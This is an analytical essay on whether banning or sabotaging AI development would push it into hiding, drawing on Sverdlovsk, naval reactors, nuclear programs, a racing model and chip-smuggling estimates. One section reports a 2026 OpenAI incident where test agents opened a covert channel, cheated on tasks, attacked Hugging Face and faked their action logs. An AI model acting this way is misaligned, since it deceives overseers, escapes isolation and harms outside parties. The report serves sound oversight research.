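In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant. Livestock died farther along the same line.

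The authorities gave out antibiotics, hosed down buildings and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they publicly blamed contaminated meat. Foreigners could not enter the city to check. The story convinced Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the study of the victims. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, and in 1988 he called the Soviet account "completely plausible". He changed his mind after the Russian government let him into the city in 1992, where autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Boris Yeltsin, who admitted the truth that year as Russia's president, had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time of the leak. He believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him as well.

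After the accident, anthrax production moved to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The strain it used was three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk. The program had already relied on distance for safety when it moved its plague researchers in 1937, and it tested its weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. That distance did not prevent an accident, which Zilinskas dates to 1972, in which the wind carried smallpox from the island to a research ship. It infected a scientist, who passed it to 11 other people. Five of them died.

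A forgotten filter could cause an accident in any factory, but secrecy clearly affected what happened afterward. When smallpox killed a photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in 1978, the British government held an inquiry and published its criticisms of the laboratory. Within a few years, only two sites in the world officially kept the virus. By contrast, laboratories elsewhere had to wait 13 years for a truthful account of the accident at Sverdlovsk.

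It is harder to show that the ban or military control made the Soviet program careless in the first place. The plant had handled dangerous germs on the edge of a city since about 1949, and the plague deaths came even earlier. Soviet civilian industry was also dangerous, and the country's worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened at an ordinary power station. A legal weapons plant in Sverdlovsk might also have run without its filter.

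### Reactors on American submarines

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines and other ships since the 1950s. Its reactor designs are secret, yet the program has one of the best safety records in the nuclear industry. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (the combined running time of all its reactors) without a reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. Two of its nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank with everyone aboard in the 1960s. Investigators did not attribute either loss to a nuclear accident, although the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down when the crew most needed power.

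Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than thirty years, interviewed prospective reactor officers himself and insisted on strict training. One office still controls reactor design, maintenance and crew training. Its director normally serves for eight years, long enough to face the results of earlier decisions. The crews also have a personal interest in safety because they live close to the reactor.

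The Soviet navy also ran nuclear submarines, at least as secretly as the US Navy, and had a much worse safety record. In 1961, a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 exposed its crew to radiation that killed eight of them within weeks. In 1985, an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten people. Secrecy and military control cannot explain the difference, because both navies had them. It more likely came from the Soviet rush to catch up and Rickover's unusual power to refuse work he thought unsafe.

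This comparison is only partly encouraging for covert AI programs, because people running a program that officially does not exist cannot ask outsiders to check it. The American navy hides its reactor designs but not the existence of the reactors, so civilian nuclear regulators can review the designs and foreign governments can test the water around visiting ships.

Engineers also understood reactors well enough to write sound procedures, and they could test designs on land before sending them to sea. Discipline helps most when people already know what to do. Nobody yet has a reliable procedure for controlling an AI system much more capable than its operators, and a disciplined crew would not provide one.

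### Why many secret weapons projects fail

Carelessness matters less if a program makes little progress. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 failed outright and that the successful ones generally took far longer than expected, even though nuclear equipment and knowledge had spread around the world. Hymans argues that building a bomb has become technically easier but managing the project is still extremely hard.

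*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* attributes much of the damage to political leaders. Scientists and engineers work best when managers respect their professional judgment and appeal to their national pride. Leaders can help by inspiring the staff and removing obstacles, but according to the book they do serious harm when they try to command the work in detail. They are very likely to do so where laws and institutions do not restrain them.

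Iraq, which still had no bomb ten years after the Osirak strike, is one of his main examples. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentions another, Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, ordered his generals to match India's 1974 nuclear test. They never did. China is the contrasting case. Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb, but the project's manager, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to make good use of his scientists, who tested a device after about half a decade. The Chinese project was also secret and military, so those traits cannot explain why the others failed.

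Bad management may make a program both slow and unsafe. An engineer who is afraid to tell a dictator that a machine is failing may also keep quiet about a leak. If so, the most reckless programs are often the least likely to succeed, and the overall danger is lower than their recklessness suggests. This protection may be weaker for AI programs. A faulty centrifuge produces no enriched uranium, so its owners have to deal with the fault, but an AI model can become steadily more capable while its developers misunderstand its goals.

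Hiding a program is itself a handicap. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang compares the strategies states have used to get nuclear weapons. Some raced openly, and some worked under the protection of a powerful ally. Those that hid put secrecy ahead of speed and usually failed. Narang counts only South Africa as having succeeded by hiding.

Part of that failure rate reflects which states hide their programs. Governments conceal nuclear programs because they expect an attack or sanctions, and their enemies often stop them. A covert AI program run by the United States or China would have more money and more experts than almost any of Narang's hiders, and foreign governments would find either country harder to coerce. The nuclear record is therefore a reason to expect that secrecy would delay an AI program, but it doesn't show by how much.

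### How a race trades safety for speed

Carelessness may also depend on how many competitors a developer has and how close they are, whether or not any of them is secret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

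A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a working AI to the losing teams depends on their enmity towards the winner, e. If e is 0, they are as happy as if they had won, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and all choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance at s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or more hostile ones, and more precautions when µ is larger, because differences in ability then matter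 more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with µ set at 1. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability equals what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
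| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Removing three of the five teams reduces the risk in every column if nothing else changes. But suppression by force would probably make the remaining teams more hostile to one another, and here raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 cancels most or all of the benefit. When every team knows every team's capability, the risk ends up higher than it was with five teams.

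Having fewer teams can be more dangerous even when enmity stays the same. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, but a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams. When µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, reducing the number of teams from five to two raises the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 2.1%.

The leader's margin matters when all capabilities are public. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety level lower by slightly more than Δ, the gap between their capabilities. It would then win with a safety level of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI is worth (1 − e) × s to it. The two outcomes are equally good for the runner-up when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

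Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and enmity is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The effect of suppression depends on whom it hits:

- Sabotage that reduces the leader's capability to 0.7 leaves it only 0.1 ahead, and the risk rises to 90%.
- Removing the leader altogether puts the second team 0.3 ahead of the third, for a risk of 70%.
- Removing the second team widens the lead to 0.7 and cuts the risk to 30%.

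Campaigns against the most advanced developer, such as sabotage under MAIM, are therefore the most likely to make the race more dangerous. An attack that widened the leader's margin would make the race safer, but it would usually help a rival of the attacker.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most care when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. But a covert program knows roughly what it can do, so the middle column of the table fits it better. In that case, whether secrecy makes teams more or less careful than full openness depends on the model's other parameters. At the lower level of enmity in the table, openness is safer, and at the higher level there is no difference. If µ were larger, secrecy would be safer at high enmity.

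Teams in the model know how many rivals they have, but Soviet officials thought they were competing with an American weapons program that had in fact closed. With µ and enmity both at 1, a team that knows it has no rivals takes every precaution. If it wrongly believes it has one rival, and doesn't know its own capability or the rival's, it cuts its safety level to 0.5 and runs a 50% risk. A developer that went into hiding after a ban would find it hard to tell whether its competitors had really stopped.

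These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model assumes that some team always builds the AI, so it leaves out the main benefit of suppression, which is that developers might be delayed or give up. It also assumes that every team knows how to make its AI safer by slowing down. In reality, a hidden team might be willing to take precautions but unaware of a problem that outsiders would have spotted.

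### AI under military control

The strike model estimates delays of one to five years, but its author doubts that the time would be used well. In the author's view, an attack meant to give researchers more time to make AI safe would push the target to scatter its frontier projects among hardened sites. Military or intelligence officials would oversee the projects directly and give priority to capabilities that could defeat the new threat. This is the author's judgment about how governments behave, since the model calculates only delays.

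The judgment is plausible, particularly about priorities. The record of the two navies suggests that military oversight need not be the most worrying part. A defence ministry could impose strict access rules and would have no reason to rush a product to market. But a government that expected another attack would want powerful AI quickly, and its safety staff would need authority like Rickover's to make it wait. Security clearances could also exclude foreign researchers who might have found a flaw.

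An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of what a closed program could miss. The company was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) with hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a system they used to download software. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

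OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

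The agents also worked on falsifying those records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. This is a serious problem for any developer that relies on such records to learn what its AI has done.

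The outsiders' objections led to better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which they had already seen. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI was also investigating the incident, so it is unclear how much it would have found alone. In a covert program, however, an incomplete first account could easily have gone uncorrected.

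This scrutiny was still limited. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of which covered whether its safeguards had worked. It could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and describing deceptive behaviour too charitably. A covert program short of cleared staff might depend on its own AI in the same way, with no outsiders to check the results.

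The incident also counts against open companies, because it happened at a commercial lab that publishes research and sells to the public. The alternative to a covert program is therefore not necessarily a careful one. Agents in a sealed government facility might have had no connection to Hugging Face. But they could still have tampered with systems inside the facility, as OpenAI's agents did, and there would have been no outside victim to report it.

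A covert program could learn from METR's published report without revealing its own failures. It would lose much of that help if suppression closed the companies that let investigators in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least to review the companies' findings. A government could give such researchers security clearances, but it would first have to tell them the program existed.

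## Estimating how large a covert AI program could be

A covert program needs chips however careful its staff are, so the number of chips that escape control limits how far it can get. American export controls, a partial form of suppression already in force, provide some evidence about leaks. In October 2022, the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Chinese companies are still allowed to develop AI with whatever chips they can get, and no American inspector checks how many they have.

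### China's four sources of compute

Analysts measure the combined computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of about 20 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
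|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used through the cloud | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models seem to need and reached nearly the same total. Counting in H100 equivalents, however, misses some differences between chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier version of the rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100 but may be better than an H100 at serving models to customers. Chinese chips may also be slower in practice than their makers advertise.

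Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute in China. Allegations in indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, and about 90% of those come from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, seems to have far fewer chips in its data centers than it imported.

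The rest of Epoch AI's figure is mainly an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, a range it based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, the low end of that range implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. A single new case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case. The two organisations' figures are similar, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because both borrowed from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

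Foreign cloud services are the largest source of compute and the hardest to measure. A Chinese company can generally rent chips outside China without breaking American rules. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check who was using their servers to train AI, but Lawfare describes the proposal as effectively dead. Network delays make ChinaTalk doubt that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs, but the delays seem unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the developer of the Chinese model Kimi almost certainly trained it on advanced Nvidia chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand.

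News reports revealed more leaks in November 2026. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on purchases by institutions that American suppliers are supposed to avoid. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two customers with Chinese owners. The licensing system has gaps too. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department granted a licence to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

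Enforcement is also increasing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions and a new licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some buyers. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), 15 security and AI policy experts want the Justice Department to find out whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips. The answer matters because inspectors under any future regime would depend heavily on the manufacturer's sales records.

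### Slower, more self-reliant or more hidden

The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers down. Transformer quotes leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei's expected capacity for the year was 750,000 chips for all of China's AI companies. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He had a motive to blame his suppliers, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has also admitted it cannot meet demand.

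Chinese labs have responded by getting more out of each chip. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributed their focus on efficiency to American controls, weaker Chinese chips and a shortage of capital.

China has also become less reliant on foreign AI chips. Mills reports that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's market for AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. By ChinaTalk's count, half of the compute in China is now Chinese-made. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate that market. Huawei's next generation of chips goes on sale in 2027, although *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that its chips still trail Nvidia's best. American policy explains only part of this shift.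 Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip when Washington lifted a ban on exports of it in 2025.

There is much less evidence that Chinese AI development itself has gone into hiding. The smuggling is secret, but the alleged users include universities and the developer of a well-known model. Selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, and in 2024 American reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to offer them. A Chinese lab has reason to hide where it got its chips, but no reason to hide its existence. So far, the controls have slowed Chinese development, made it more self-reliant, and driven its supply routes into hiding more than its projects.

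A ban on development itself would give the projects the same reason to hide that smugglers have now. The present controls may also have made such a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors would rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips, and China is building a chip industry that doesn't depend on those companies. Inspectors would then have to watch a second supply chain, in a country that could refuse to let them in.

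### How many chips could stay hidden

Under a strict global regime, inspectors would search for every existing chip and track every new one from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could probably control the chips they know about. They could also control new chips, because so few factories make them. They would be most likely to fail at finding existing chips that were never declared.

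Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners holds 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who bought a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI had located data centers holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites listed about 86,000, and sales records would still show an owner for the 50,000 missing from that inventory.

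The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that proposed the draft agreement on superintelligence, expects a determined search to account for many more chips than sales data alone would. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but stresses that nobody knows.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made another estimate for Plan A, its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group thinks the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote part of the plan. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another.

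| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten: owner not yet traced | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: left after more tracing | About 1 million | 5% |
| MIRI researcher: would escape the search | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% |
| AI Futures Project: would escape the search | 300,000 | 1.5% |

The estimates from Koopmanschap and Barten are closer to an upper limit, since most of the untraced owners are presumably ordinary businesses that would declare their chips. The lower two rows are predictions about an untried search, made by people who want governments to carry it out. Enforcement against chip smuggling into China is much weaker than such a search would be, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that the smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute, twice the leak that the AI Futures Project expects. If the Chinese government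 joined a regime in good faith, however, it could find many of those chips in its own companies' data centers.

The 1.5% figure may be deliberately cautious. The AI Futures Project gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute for a well-run Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before a deal.

### Why waiting makes the leak larger

A leak of 1.5% is about 300,000 chips out of 20.2 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection by Kokotajlo's group, put the global stock at 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and 1.5% of that would be 1.5 million. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, it will increase fivefold in about 20 months.

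The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the covert stock is also 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of it later. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be 0.75% of the total. If a search starts a few years later, it can miss half as large a share of the chips and still leave five times as many hidden.

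Delay has this effect only while new chips go untracked. If governments began tracking chips from the factory now, chips made later would add little to the hidden stock, even if governments took years to agree on anything else.

A small share of the world's compute could support a large covert program. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research, roughly half of its total. A covert program with no customers could use all of its compute for research. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would have nearly twice as much research compute as OpenAI had then, and with 300,000 it would have about a third as much.

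Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open ones, and his group calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That argument depends partly on the terms of the agreement. Plan A lets licensed projects keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, so a covert project falls further behind at first. The licensed projects then pause at about the level of top human experts, indefinitely if necessary, which gives the covert project time to catch up. If an agreement stopped everybody else from the start, a covert project would have much less ground to make up, and could eventually have the most capable AI in the world even if it advanced slowly.

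### What inspectors can see from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment on its roof or grounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses satellite pictures of this equipment to estimate a site's power. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building just big enough to hold the chips. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles what many hospitals and hotels have. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

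Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but are much less reliable below that. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single analysis, in which software classified satellite images and missed four data centers, all smaller than 10 MW. Four misses are too few to establish exactly where detection becomes unreliable, and intelligence agencies may do better than outside researchers. The threshold could also become less useful over time, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

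Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough to check. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

Four proposed agreements would cap the total calculations in a training run at levels from 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. The table compares these caps with how much training a hidden cluster could do. The times assume that each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

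| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Satellite detection if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Near the limit | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | 10 months | 790 years |

A cluster near the limit of satellite detection could break the strictest cap in days but would need most of a decade to break the loosest. How much a missed site matters depends on how much training a dangerous system requires, which nobody knows.

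Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger one difficult to hide. They also say the evidence on deliberate concealment is limited.

A large hidden stock of chips is easier to find than any one small site. Three hundred thousand H100s in one place would draw about 300 MW, thirty times the threshold for satellite detection. If the owner divided them among 30 sites and inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each site in a given year, they would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each site's discovery is independent of the others. Each site also needs staff who might talk, and one discovery could lead inspectors to the rest.

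### Why research is harder to see than training

Finding better AI methods takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

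MIRI's researcher, citing similar early evidence, estimates that about two thirds of innovations need less computing power than 16 H100s provide. If so, even thorough chip controls would block only about a third of such work. But this count treats all innovations as equally valuable, and some of the most important ones bring much of their benefit only in large models.

Researchers at AI companies also report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale. The study lists only methods that had succeeded in a finished model, and it took large runs to separate them from the failures. A covert program could produce promising ideas on a few servers, but it would need many more chips to learn which ones work at scale. If it tested them on declared chips, inspectors could notice an unapproved method in a large run, so it would have to use its hidden chips for testing as well as for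 the final model.

People may be easier to monitor than small experiments. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, according to MIRI's researcher, and only a few hundred of them may be critical to progress. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research. Inspectors could interview these people, and former colleagues might notice if a group of them disappeared from public work.

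### How far a ban would cut research

Scher expects criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its former level. He calls this estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is.

A fall of 90% or more would be much steeper than the drop in American drinking at the start of Prohibition, estimated at about 70%. There is reason to expect a bigger effect on AI, because frontier research depends on investors who want a legal product to sell and on a small number of highly paid people, most of whom could earn a good living doing something else.

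The estimate is less convincing for a state's covert program. A researcher whose own government asks for secret work has little reason to fear prosecution at home and may be punished for refusing. The government can also fund the work if private investors leave. A ban could reduce the total effort by perhaps 95% by eliminating nearly all commercial research, yet leave the most dangerous part, a well-funded military project, untouched.

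Progress might also fall less than research effort does, because the remaining researchers would probably concentrate on the most promising ideas. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would still improve at about a third of their present rate.

### Ageing chips against better algorithms

MIRI's researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and searches continue, but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. Better algorithms counteract this loss by letting each remaining chip do more.

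Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the hidden chips fail each year and the program cannot replace them. After ten years, it would have 35% of them left. Suppose also that new algorithms tripled each chip's effective compute every year before the ban. The table shows the result for three rates of algorithmic progress after the ban.

| Algorithmic progress after the ban | Gain per chip over ten years | Program's effective compute after ten years |
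|---|---|---|
| 1% of the former rate | 1.1 times | 0.4 times the starting level |
| 10% of the former rate | 3 times | About the starting level |
| One third of the former rate | 39 times | 14 times the starting level |

If progress slows as much as Scher estimates effort would fall, the program gets weaker or stays about the same. If progress continues at a third of its former rate, as the MIRI researcher guesses, the program becomes far more capable even as its stock of old hardware shrinks. Even if the chips failed faster, at a fifth per year, effective compute in the last row would still quadruple in a decade.

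If an agreement allows researchers to keep publishing better training methods, a covert program can use them without having to discover them itself. Astral Codex Ten predicts that gradual improvement in these methods will eventually defeat any such agreement. Once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI, someone could break the agreement with a few undeclared machines anywhere.

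### When AI does the research

The guesses about key staff and criminal penalties depend on people doing most of the research. Scher notes that the leading companies are already automating parts of it, and expects AI to do a substantially larger share within several years. A program with a saved copy of a capable model would need fewer experts. Criminal penalties would not deter the model, and inspectors could not detect the project by noticing that a well-known scientist had left her job.

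Copies of the model would still need chips to run on, and they would compete for those chips with the experiments they proposed. It is unclear how much this would limit them, because nobody has publicly established how far compute constrains frontier research. If running experiments is the bottleneck, a thousand more copies would mostly wait for the same hardware, but if the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people, they could restore much of what the ban had taken away.

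Automating AI research would help inspectors in one respect, because close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. Governments could check what models on declared chips are working on, but not models on hidden chips, and Scher warns that smaller models may run on consumer hardware. Scher gives automated research as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement early, while inspectors can still concentrate on a few hundred or a few thousand people.

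## Choosing measures that drive less development into hiding

A developer that expects enforcement will compare what it can achieve in the open with what it can achieve in hiding, so the number of covert programs depends partly on how enforcers treat the projects they can see. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its owner if it operates openly without interference, but only 40 in hiding, because secrecy slows the work. If enforcers find and close a quarter of hidden projects, hiding is worth 30 on average. If they also destroy 80% of visible projects, staying visible is worth 20 on average, so the owner hides. Limits that only halved the value of a visible project would leave it worth 50, and the owner would have no reason to hide.

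Enforcers who destroy 80% of visible projects could still discourage hiding, but only if they find more than half of the hidden ones. These figures are invented, and enforcers would not know the real ones, but they can still ask whether a measure makes openness or hiding more attractive.

### Destroying sites or controlling chip manufacture

A government could attack data centers without anyone else's consent, and could begin within hours of deciding to. But it can hit only the sites it knows about, and the attack gives every owner a reason to make the next site harder to find. Controls on chip manufacture limit both visible and hidden programs, because both depend on the supply of chips.

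Inspectors would have few places to watch. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory these chips need. MIRI suggests that inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production and check that the owners dispose of defective parts.

These controls depend on cooperation from the countries where the factories are. China is building its own chip industry and could refuse. The controls also don't affect existing chips, so governments would have to introduce them before most people thought the danger was urgent.

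### Whether a threat of sabotage keeps projects visible

MAIM works only if each state can see a rival's project and damage it, so its supporters want governments to deliberately leave their AI projects exposed. Governments would build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would tell one another which developments would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. They would accept some outside checks so that a rival would not mistake a data center serving customers for one building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternative is an opaque, heavily fortified race, which would make panic more likely.

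Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts in AI Frontiers that governments could monitor AI development reliably. They can count chips and data centers, but those counts don't reveal a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might see chips accumulating and sabotage a harmless cloud computing project, or it might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

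Arnold also expects rivals to make observation harder. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its progress, hunt for spies and spread false information to look further behind than it is. Even foreign spies sent only to monitor a project could be a threat, because anyone who can learn how close it is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods.

Wildeford describes a strategy in which the United States would fortify its data centers, promise massive retaliation and obscure its progress, so that China would not know where or when to strike. He calls this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without a firm agreement on what would provoke an attack. If the United States chose this strategy, the threat of sabotage would have produced the secrecy that MAIM's supporters want to avoid.

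In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), researcher David Abecassis argues that the plan is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when its rival has done something that would trigger sabotage. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or property unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist the blackmail. Such threats would also give the owners of harmless data centers a reason to hide them.

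He adds that American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in the tabletop exercises he knows of. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he has never seen it stop either one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that imprecise limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also think that if a rival handed its AI research over to AI systems, other states would have months or years to react before superintelligence arrived. In their view, poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspection. A rival that ignored early sabotage and fortified its sites would have less to spend on research and would reveal its hostile intentions.

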